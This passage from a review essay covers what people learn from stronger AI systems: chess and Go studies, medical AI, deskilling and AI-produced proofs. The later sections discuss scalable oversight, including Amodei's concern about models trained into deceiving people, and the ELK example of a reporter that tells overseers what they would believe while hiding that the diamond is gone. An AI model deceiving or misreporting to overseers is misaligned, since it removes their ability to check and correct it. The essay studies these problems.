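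The puzzles also changed between the tests, because the grandmasters had seen the answers to the first set. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, so neither set should be harder on average, but with only four puzzles per concept, chance can strongly affect the scores. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error can't be right. Given those rises and falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 times its standard error (the reported figures would make it about seven times). An improvement is still likely, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figures suggest.

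The scoring is another limitation, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its moves are usually excellent, but a position can have two good moves, and a grandmaster who found the other one got no credit. Some grandmasters also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but decided against it, so they may have learned more than their scores show. The scores can also overstate understanding, because a pupil who has picked up AlphaZero's habits can match its moves without understanding them.

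Four puzzles can establish little about whether someone has learned an individual concept. On the concept behind the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, and the researchers suggest that people can learn it. On another concept, preferring space to extra pieces, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another afterwards. The researchers conclude that this grandmaster didn't learn the concept. Both conclusions are reasonable guesses, but either result could easily be due to chance.

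Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept, which is fair. They have good evidence that AlphaZero contains concepts that another network can learn from examples, and some evidence that grandmasters benefit from studying them. They haven't shown that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts or now play better chess.

### Rules that help and rules that harm

Experiments on Michie's ultra-strong criterion have a control group by design, because the criterion requires a comparison with self-study. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues turn this into a simple measure:

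effect of the explanation = accuracy after the explanation − accuracy after self-study

The explanation is beneficial if the result is positive and harmful if it is negative. Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment on the criterion, teaching people relational concepts such as "grandparent", and found the explanation beneficial. Ai and colleagues found both benefit and harm within a single game.

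The researchers had first run three trials with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, partly because most adults already played it well. So they disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

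A learning program worked out rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to make a move that gives the player two threats and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one threat, so the player wins with the other. The three-move rule is to create one threat, having checked that the two-move rule will apply after the opponent's reply. The two-move rule is short, but the three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full.

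The main comparison involved 58 online participants with middling scores on a first test. During training, half saw explanations and half saw only which move was right.

- One-move wins: the explanations made no significant difference.
- Two-move wins: people who saw explanations did better than people who taught themselves (*p* = 0.028).
- Three-move wins: people did worse after seeing the explanations (*p* = 0.005).

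Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with two limits, which together form their "cognitive window". The first is on the size of a rule. They model a learner in this game as searching through all the rules that might be true. Each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32, so there are about a million rules with four clauses and 34 billion with seven. When participants wrote down their strategies, the online group rarely covered more than two clauses and a group of students rarely more than four. People who studied the seven-clause rule probably picked up a fragment and misapplied it.

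A rule also helps only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem directly. For example, when a player can win in one move, a rule to look for the winning move saves no work because the player would do that anyway.

The theory fits the results well, but the researchers estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same experiments. A fair test would fix the limits first and then predict which rules will harm a new group's performance. Even if the theory is wrong, an explanation can be true, complete and in plain language and still leave people worse at the task.

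One remedy is to split a large rule into lessons. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes an experiment on sorting. Some people first learned to merge two lists and others started with sorting, with or without explanations of merging. A later paper by the same group reports that step-by-step explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method that sorts a long list by merging shorter ones.

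### Explanations that a language model writes

In these studies, experts wrote templates that turned the program's rules into sentences, which takes effort for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton tried to automate this work. A program learned rules for finding the faulty part of an electrical circuit. Some language models then described the rules, others combined the descriptions into explanations, and a third set scored the explanations. People checked the best-scoring ones for errors before using them.

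The strategy was to choose the test that tells you the most. If a fraction *p* of the possible faults would give one result and the rest would give the other, the information gained, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gains 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gains only 0.54. The researchers scored each choice by the information it gained relative to the best test available. This score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it gives a nearly ideal choice nearly full marks, whereas the grandmasters got no credit for a good move that wasn't AlphaZero's.

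After training on circuits, participants also had to find a blockage in a system of water pipes and a number in an ordered list. The strategy for circuits works on both tasks, so these tests show whether people learned the strategy or just memorised facts about circuits.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves, 62 read the automated explanations and 42 read short explanations by an expert. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three subjects. Yet the language models acting as judges had scored explanations from the automated system above the old handwritten templates for games and sorting, and those templates had helped people learn.

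Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those who read the expert's explanations did clearly better on circuits than those who taught themselves, while the automated explanations still made no difference. The expert's explanations were brief and gave the central rule, while the automated ones were better organised but wordy. This was an exploratory analysis of part of the sample, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

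The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and newer models may well write better lessons. But a developer can't find out by asking another model to grade the lessons, because the model judges in this study rewarded depth and detail, the qualities most likely to push an explanation outside the cognitive window.

### A checklist for teaching studies

A teaching study should include a control group that spends the same time on the same problems without the explanation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley describe an experiment by Warren and colleagues that taught people about blood alcohol levels. People who learned from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the answer, got 63.6% of new cases right, only slightly more than the control group's 59.0%. A study that aims to teach a particular concept needs a second control group, which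 sees the system's solutions to unrelated problems. Otherwise the researchers can't tell whether people learned the concept or just got used to the system's style.

The final test should use problems that differ in substance from those in the first test. In the Island Game experiment, the final questions were rotated and flipped versions of the first ones, so they were a mild test of whether people can generalise. Half the learners should get set A first and set B last, and the other half the reverse, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out.

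Learners may do well for an hour because the examples are fresh in their minds. A second test some weeks later, again with new problems, shows what they have kept.

An independent measure, rather than the teacher's own answer, should determine what is correct. In chess, a different engine could measure how much each move improves or worsens the position, so that a good move gets credit even if it differs from the teacher's.

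Here is how the main studies compare:

| | Control group | Unseen problems | Delayed test | Independent scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | Yes, random images | Yes | None reported | Yes, known labels |
| Mac Aodha and colleagues | Yes, random images | Yes | None reported | Yes, known labels |
| Schut and colleagues | No | Yes | None reported | No, AlphaZero's move |
| Ai and colleagues | Yes, self-study | Partly, rotated and flipped | None reported | Yes, provably best moves |
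| *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* | Yes, self-study | Yes, including new subjects | None reported | Yes, information gained |

The AlphaZero study is the only one of the five that tried to teach something people didn't already know, and it meets the fewest of these conditions. This is partly because there are very few top chess players, and they have little time to spare. But a researcher could run the missing controls on a few dozen strong club players, using concepts from an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that would still be new to them.

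## What people have learned from stronger systems in practice

Teaching experiments usually last an hour or so, but professional Go players have had years to study programs much stronger than they are, and their living depends on improving. Records of their games show whether they improved, but it is harder to tell what helped them. They may have needed some view of how the program reached its moves (transparency), or watching its moves or playing against it (exposure) may have been enough.

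### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) compares more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman AI arrived. They also played more moves that did not appear in earlier records, and this novelty became associated with better decisions. The researchers also tested whether players were just replaying moves they had memorised from the programs.

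This is good evidence that professionals improved, but it can't separate the effects of transparency and exposure, because by 2021 the players had had plenty of both. An earlier study tried to separate them using the gap between two events. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and players could study its games but not its calculations. In October 2017 volunteers released Leela Zero, an open-source program that anyone could run. Tools built on it displayed its candidate moves, its estimate of the chance of winning after each one, and the replies it predicted. A player could also try a different move and see how much it lowered the estimated chance of winning.

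Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For every move, they calculated

gap = estimated chance of winning after the AI's choice − estimated chance of winning after the player's choice

If Leela Zero estimates a player's chance of winning at 54% after its own preferred move and 51% after the move the player made, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

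The gap barely changed in the 19 months when players had only AlphaGo's games to study. It fell clearly after the open-source programs arrived, though only in the first 50 moves of a game. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning, not just its actions.

Time trends can have many causes, so they also looked for a control group and found one in the army. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players in the army could enter at most one tournament a month, and they had neither the time nor the computers to study with AI. The researchers estimated how much more the gap changed for players with access to AI than for those without:

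| Period, compared with the time before AlphaGo | Extra change in the gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's games only | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| After open-source programs | −0.28 | 0.09 |

Only the second estimate is statistically significant. Military service might have hurt players' decisions anyway, so the researchers ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect.

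The army comparison makes it much more likely that access to the programs caused the improvement. It says less about transparency. The two estimates differ by about 0.20 points, and if one treats them as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.16. So the control group doesn't clearly show that the second period helped more than the first. (The overall time trend does, but it lacks a control.)

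The open-source programs also differed from AlphaGo's games in several ways. A professional with Leela Zero could ask about any position, including one they had misplayed the day before, get an answer in seconds, and play against the program for as long as they liked. AlphaGo's published games numbered little more than a hundred, and DeepMind did not release 50 of them, in which AlphaGo played itself, until May 2017. Players may have improved because of the calculations the programs displayed, or because they had unlimited practice with immediate feedback.

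The dates are also slightly unclear, because *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the first public release of an AI-powered Go program, Leela, to February 2017, within the period that Shin and colleagues treat as AlphaGo only.

Another worry is that Leela Zero, which was used to score the players' moves, was also one of the programs they had learned from. A player who picks up its habits gets a smaller gap even if some of those habits are no better than the old ones. But winners had smaller gaps than losers on average (3.43 against 3.88 points), so the measure does reflect something that helps players win.

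Researchers could easily run a cleaner test by giving two groups of club players the same program for the same number of hours and hiding the winning chances and expected replies from one group.

### Memorised moves and general ideas

Gains confined to the opening look like memorisation, because Go openings recur and a player can study the program's moves at home and replay them in a tournament. By move 80 the position is usually new. Shin and colleagues found no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140, even though players had the most room to improve in the middle of the game, where their moves fell furthest short of the AI's.

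Memorising a stronger system's moves helps people play against it. In the second game of Shin Jin-seo's handicap match against KataGo in July 2026, the program played one of the intricate corner sequences that AI had introduced. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board. In *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse tells the game designer Frank Lantz that Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers beforehand. Settling so much of the board suited Shin, who had a two-stone head start, because it left less room for things to go wrong.

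Shin's win in the third game is harder to attribute to memory, because KataGo opened differently. The Korea Times reports that he won by 11.5 points. He had started with an advantage of about 18.5, so he gave up only about 7 points over 221 moves. According to Morse, ordinary professionals lose about 90% of their casual games against FineArt, another top program, with the same head start. He also notes that the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap games. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, said that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult without ten years of learning from AI, though this is a guess that nobody can test.

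Morse describes one idea that Go players have learned from programs and can put into words. Players used to learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, more or less as complete units. The programs break off these sequences whenever something elsewhere on the board matters more. Morse says the real lesson of AI was that a player can abandon any sequence at any point, depending on the rest of the board, although people had expected to get new sequences to copy. Players can apply this idea to positions that no program has analysed for them.

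Move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against Lee is a smaller example. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describes the move. Players had learned from childhood to play this kind of move, a shoulder hit, only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver says that people now consider it reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. If so, they learned this from seeing the move, since AlphaGo displayed no reasons for it. But this is a modest achievement, because knowing that a move is permissible doesn't tell a player when to make it.

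Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, is more pessimistic than Morse. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, an article excerpted by Graham, she says that top players haven't yet deduced the general principles behind AI moves. Her view is compatible with Morse's, because players have learned some useful ideas from the programs without having anything like a theory of why the programs play as they do.

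How a Go program displays its evaluation seems to affect how useful it is for learning. Earlier programs reported only a chance of winning. KataGo also estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game, and Morse says this immediately made it a better educational tool than its predecessors. The developers made the program report a quantity that players already used, so nobody had to look inside the network or invent a concept. Much of the value of transparency in Go plausibly came from such simple choices, though Morse is one teacher giving his impression.

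### Has the middle game changed?

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for influence beyond the opening. They studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when the fates of many parts of the board depend on one another. They calculated it in four steps:

1. KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point on the board.
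2. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point and ask KataGo again.
3. They draw a network that links groups of stones and contested areas. A link is stronger if the predictions for its two ends shift together, and if the two are close to each other.
4. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, a number that grows when many strong links connect to one another.

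Professional Go games had more tension after 2016 than before, closer to the level in Leela Zero's games. Among amateurs, stronger players' games have less tension, because beginners get into messy local fights. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that general improvement alone can't explain the rise among professionals, and that players have learned from AI to leave more of the board unresolved.

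The researchers' timeline weakens their argument. Tension was fairly stable until 2007 and began rising around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. They link the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals had little reason to copy programs far weaker than themselves, so something else probably started the trend. AI may well have accelerated it, since the trend peaked between 2016 and 2019.

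Players who take on more complicated positions don't necessarily play them well. In evenly balanced games, human players' error rate still climbs steadily through the late middle game. This fits Shin and colleagues' finding that players closed the gap only in the opening.

### A narrower range of openings

One drawback of learning from the same few AI programs is that players' openings become less varied. Choi and colleagues measured this in nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021, using the first eight moves in each corner. Before AI-powered programs were public, the four most popular patterns made up between 8% and 13% of those played. Afterwards, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37%. The most popular pattern of the AI era had hardly ever appeared before, and it soon accounted for 18.7% on its own.

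They also used an index that economists apply to market concentration:

*HHI* = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + *s₃*² + …

where each *s* is one pattern's share. If 200 patterns were equally common, the index would be 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. If only 20 were, it would be 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. The index for Go rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so the variety of openings shrank as much as if players had gone from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

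The new patterns are better balanced between the two players, as standard patterns are meant to be, and people who discover the right answer naturally converge on it. Players also spent less time on these openings and more on the later stages, where they couldn't prepare. But a community that learns from a few similar programs can share their mistakes. KataGo's weakness in handling surrounded rings of stones went unnoticed for years while professionals studied with it. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, fans also complain that the openings have become repetitive.

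The strongest players changed the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs don't explain why a pattern is better, and only the best players can work it out for themselves. If they are right, better explanations would help weaker players catch up. But the difference could also arise because top players had more time to study, faster computers, or rivals who punished old-fashioned openings. Adopting a pattern also doesn't prove that a player understands it.

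Choi and colleagues say that the programs don't explain, while Shin and colleagues say that the same kind of program reveals its reasoning. Both descriptions are fair. A program that displays its expected replies comes closer to a faithful explanation than most heatmaps do, because it uses those calculations to choose its move. But it doesn't supply the general rule that a human teacher would offer.

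### Chess computers as practice partners

People can improve without that kind of help, and even without a superhuman partner. Chess computers came on the market in the late 1970s, two decades before a machine beat the world champion. Western players could buy them, but players in the Soviet Union couldn't because microchips were scarce there, according to INSEAD Knowledge. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference as a natural experiment, with data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, and found that access to the computers improved people's play.

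The computers helped because they were available to play at any time, whereas good human opponents are hard to find, especially for someone who lives far from a strong club. This kind of learning, by exposure or practice, explains part of what happened in Go without involving transparency.

But even an excellent computer opponent may not teach players everything they need against people. *Training with AI* also reports that players who trained with computers didn't learn to exploit typical human errors, because the computers made different kinds of mistakes.

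Gaessler and Piezunka's result also doesn't fit the 2016 scheme, which reserves teaching for systems significantly stronger than people. A machine that loses to masters can still teach club players, and perhaps give some practice to players stronger than it is.

### What doctors learned from heatmaps

In Go and chess, nobody can easily tell which part of what people learned came from transparency. Its contribution is clearer in two medical studies, because researchers took a specific idea from an explanation and taught it to people.

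*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Philipp Tschandl, Christoph Rinner and colleagues, describes a network that was better than people at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, patches of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer. For these patches, heatmaps often highlighted the surrounding skin as well as the lesion. Doctors usually concentrate on the lesion, but there is a good medical reason to look at the skin around it, because long exposure to the sun damages that skin too. The researchers taught medical students to check the surrounding skin, and the students' diagnoses of these lesions improved.

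A developer debugging this network might have drawn the opposite conclusion, because a heatmap that covers the background is the classic sign of a spurious cue, like the snow behind the wolf. The two cases can't be told apart from the heatmap alone. The researchers needed to know how sunlight affects skin to recognise that the background was informative, and they needed to test students to find out whether the idea was useful.

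The second study examined a network that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists couldn't do at all. Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried to find out how it does this, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They looked at visual explanations of the network's decisions and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. They tested these on separate images, and nine showed a significant difference. They then tested those nine on another set, and five were significant again. In male eyes, for instance, the blood vessels were longer in total and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

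Finally, they taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or a group of non-experts, but afterwards they did much better.

This is the best example so far of people learning from a network to do something that nobody knew how to do. The skill has no direct use, since doctors can ask patients their sex, but that made it a good test, because the right answers were available and nobody had already learned it from a textbook. The researchers sensibly treated the explanations as a source of guesses. Nine of their 14 guesses failed at one of the two stages, so teaching all 14 straight from the pictures would have meant teaching mostly unconfirmed claims.

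The design doesn't show that the network used these five features, and it may have relied on something else correlated with them. This hardly matters for teaching, because the features are real and people can use them. Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires a comparison with self-study, but this design only compares scores from before and after the lesson, so some of the gain could come from practice with the images.

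### Losing a skill

Using an AI system can also make people worse at doing the job without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in Poland, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four centres introduced a system that marks suspicious spots on the screen in real time. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system before and after its introduction.

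| | Colonoscopies without AI | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small. The study was also observational, so the drop may have other causes. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. An experiment would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system for some months and then test them all unaided.

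If the effect is real, a lack of transparency isn't an obvious cause. A box around a suspicious spot is an explanation that the doctor can check by looking at the spot. The box helps them judge that one spot, but it also relieves them of having to search, so they may well get worse at searching.

Go professionals study with AI but play without it, because tournaments forbid help, so they soon discover whether they have learned anything. The endoscopists, by contrast, had AI help while they worked. This difference may matter more for people's skills than how much the system explains. A hospital could copy the Go players by having doctors record what they see before the system's boxes appear, or by scheduling regular sessions without the system and telling each doctor their results.

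Feedback is probably part of the difference too. Berger and colleagues re-examined three experiments that had data on individual decisions, and found that people learned over time to follow a better system only when the task gave them informative signals. A Go player sees the effect of a mistake within minutes, while an endoscopist who misses an adenoma may not find out for years.

### A proof that few people can read

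Mathematics now faces an extreme form of the problem from the 2016 teaching stage. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them every day. Mathematicians had been looking for a case where the equations break down, because it might reveal why they normally work.

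NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem for 88 hours. They produced a 166-page manuscript and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If the code compiles, the conclusion follows, and people only have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about.

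The code compiled, and mathematicians accept that the problem is solved. Learning from the solution has been much harder. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the manuscript doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas connect. He thinks it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

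This proof is completely transparent in the sense that every step is on the page, and a computer has checked a full set of steps. But a mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem needs the two or three ideas that make it work, and these are hard to find in 166 pages where every step gets equal weight. The complete description of a network, which Selvaraju and colleagues called the only fully faithful explanation, has the same drawback.

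The manuscript and the Lean code also did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study, published online on 6 October, in which a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the manuscript's. OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

The theorem still holds, but this makes its proof harder to learn from. Someone who studies the manuscript is reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked. If they get stuck on a step, they can't be sure whether they have misunderstood it or found a mistake, and they can't look it up in the code, because the code proves the theorem differently. To make a proof useful for teaching, a developer would have to link each section of the text to the part of the code that verifies it.

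Readers of the Navier–Stokes manuscript had to find its overall plan themselves. Some mathematicians would say that this kind of difficulty isn't new. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, from early 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London points out that there are already papers with 20 authors in which each understands one part and nobody understands the whole. With those papers, though, there is someone to ask about every part. Computers have helped with proofs since 1976, when mathematicians split the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) into thousands of cases for a machine to check, but those mathematicians understood why checking the cases was enough.

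Readers have also lost a useful warning sign, because AI can make a bad argument look professional. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, observes in the same article that weak mathematicians used to write badly and emphasise the wrong things, so a reader could often tell that the work was poor. Lean can check by computer whether a proof is correct, but not whether a well-written account of it has picked out the right ideas.

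The Jacobian conjecture says roughly that if a function built from polynomials stretches or squashes space by the same amount everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with an AI model had refuted it in three or more dimensions. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but unlikely to be found by brute force.

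A counterexample is much better to learn from than a 166-page argument, because a mathematician can compute with it, change a coefficient and see what breaks. But that doesn't explain where the counterexample came from. If brute force would almost certainly have missed it, some structure presumably makes it work, and finding that structure is a separate job from checking the answer. Tao's word "digestion" fits this job, which people can start right away when the answer is short.

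Mathematicians have made slow progress digesting the longer proofs. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, also using AI, and rushed out their preliminary results after OpenAI's announcement. He told NPR that these aren't well written either, but the introduction at least has all the key ideas. At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, mathematicians were still complaining that AI labs had flooded the field with nearly impenetrable papers.

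By then OpenAI had announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them so that experts could start working out what they mean. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. OpenAI has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody else can learn from it. Buzzard told the meeting that the labs were doing only one part of the job.

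STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires each submission to its 2027 edition to have a video in which an author explains the work. Its committee says in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

A video is a better test of understanding than a manuscript because someone has to decide what to say first and what to leave out. It is still fairly easy to pass, since an author could have a model write the script and then rehearse it. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. The hardest test would be to give the author a related problem and see whether the idea helps them solve it, and the Go player faces this test in every game.

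## Checking a stronger system's work

In the three-stage claim, people learn from a system once it is much stronger than they are. But someone who gets an answer from such a system usually wants to know first whether it is right, and may have no way to tell. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a billion lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably assess. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Here, transparency is meant to help people check work they couldn't judge unaided, a purpose the 2016 paragraph leaves out.

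In the invented example from the section on measurement, the stronger system could teach the person to get 18 more cases right. But the system and the person both get another 2 cases wrong. Someone still has to find those 2, and the person can't tell them apart from the 18 using their own judgement.

Checking a stronger system's work borrows tools from both debugging and trust, and a defender of the 2016 scheme could count it as one or the other. But a developer who debugs a weak system already has the right answers, and a user who decides whether to trust a comparable system can compare its reasons with their own. People who oversee a much stronger system may have neither the right answers nor reasons of their own to compare.

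### Why good behaviour isn't enough

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people will have to look inside strong models because they can't rely on the models' behavior. One of his main worries is that training might produce a system that deceives people. He compares testing for deception from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might reveal something but which nobody would rely on.

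He also proposes that developers train models by other methods and reserve interpretability as an independent check, much as a teacher keeps exam questions from the class. Like Olah and his co-authors, he warns against training a model to look good under inspection. He adds that developers shouldn't inspect a model too often during one training run, because each adjustment they make in response makes the check a little less independent.

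The argument shows why inspection would be valuable, but not that it works. Amodei said in 2025 that he would bet on reliable inspection within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He conceded that nobody had yet found solid evidence of a model deceiving people to gain power in the real world. In early 2026, tools that read a model's internals still gave almost no help in finding the hardest planted faults in *AuditBench*.

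*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a related problem that can arise even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. In the paper's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there, including what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture doesn't change, people watching the screen will think the diamond is safe, even though the system's internal activity may contain the information that it is gone.

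The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that reads its internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they are confident of the answer, but two very different reporters could pass this training. One translates what the system has computed about the vault, while the other predicts what a person looking at the screen would believe and gives that as its answer.

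| | Diamond in place | Diamond stolen in plain view | Diamond stolen, camera altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person would believe | Safe | Gone | Safe |
| Reporter that translates the system's information | Safe | Gone | Gone |
| Reporter that predicts human belief | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The reporters differ only in the last column, where people most need help. Adding more such cases to the training data doesn't necessarily fix this. If the altered camera fools people, they will label the case "safe", and training will favour the reporter that predicts what people believe.

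Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training strategies, looked for a way each could fail, and found no strategy that held up in the worst case. Their problem is a strong argument for transparency because the two reporters give the same answers in training but compute them differently. Someone who could see how a reporter arrives at "safe" might be able to tell which of the two it is.

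Others hope that a strong model will generalise well from imperfect teaching. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for a fallible human supervisor. They then measure how much of the difference in ability the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

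Lang and colleagues improved on the basic method by also training the strong model to estimate whether it can answer a question. When the estimate was high, they used the model's own answer as the label instead of the supervisor's. On science questions, the weak supervisor scored 64.7% and the strong model scored 83.3% after this training. The strong model would have scored 93.4% with correct labels, so the method recovered 65% of the gap. On two sets of reading questions, it recovered only 15% and 35%.

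A model that only reproduced its supervisor's beliefs would have scored about 64.7%, so the strong model evidently did more than that. This is encouraging, but the supervisor was GPT-2, a small model from 2019 whose errors may be fairly random. An altered camera misleads everyone in the same way, and a strong model could learn such a consistent error much more easily. Lang and colleagues also needed questions with known answers to train the estimate.

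### Are stronger systems harder to explain?

If people need transparency most when systems are strongest, it matters whether strong systems are also the hardest to understand. Olah once drew a curve of how he expected this to go, which *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes. It has four parts:

- Very simple models are clear. A linear regression, for instance, gives each input a single weight that anyone can read.
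- Somewhat larger models are confusing. They lack the capacity to represent the right concepts, so they rely on muddled substitutes.
- Models that approach human ability become clearer again, because they have room for the concepts that people use.
- Models beyond human ability become hard to understand once more. Their concepts are still crisp, but they are alien to people.

The final drop in interpretability is close to what Kim's diagram would suggest, since a system that surpasses people relies more on concepts outside the human circle. Hubinger suspected that the drop was an artefact of assuming that people would have no help understanding the system. If they had AI tools to help them, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

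Olah later warned people not to take the curve too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. He did think there was some pattern behind it, at least in image models. A network for recognising handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. AlexNet, a much larger network from 2012, is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1, from 2014, seems clearer still. But these were informal observations, and he listed several explanations besides the original one:

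- Small models may have memorised quirks of their training data. Larger image models trained on harder datasets, which left less room for memorising.
- The later models may mix up their concepts less. Networks often store more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units, which researchers call superposition. It makes single units hard to read.
- Memorising may itself encourage superposition, so the first two causes could combine.
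- The pattern may be peculiar to image models, or just to the ones he happened to study.

Olah suspected a mixture of these, and thought superposition mattered most in language models. If muddled concepts caused the confusion, models should become clearer as they improve, until they pass human level. If superposition caused it, clarity depends on how a network stores its concepts, and better tools for separating them could help at any level of ability.

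In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could tell what individual units in nine image classifiers respond to. They picked 84 units at random from each classifier. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then said which of two new images would activate it more. Someone who understood what the unit responds to should choose correctly, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

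People got about 80% right for every model when the examples were ordinary photographs. Neither larger networks nor more training data helped, even though the largest network had 13 times as many weights as the smallest and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None of the models was easier to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. The 80% figure also overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two new images were the most extreme ones available. Scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images.

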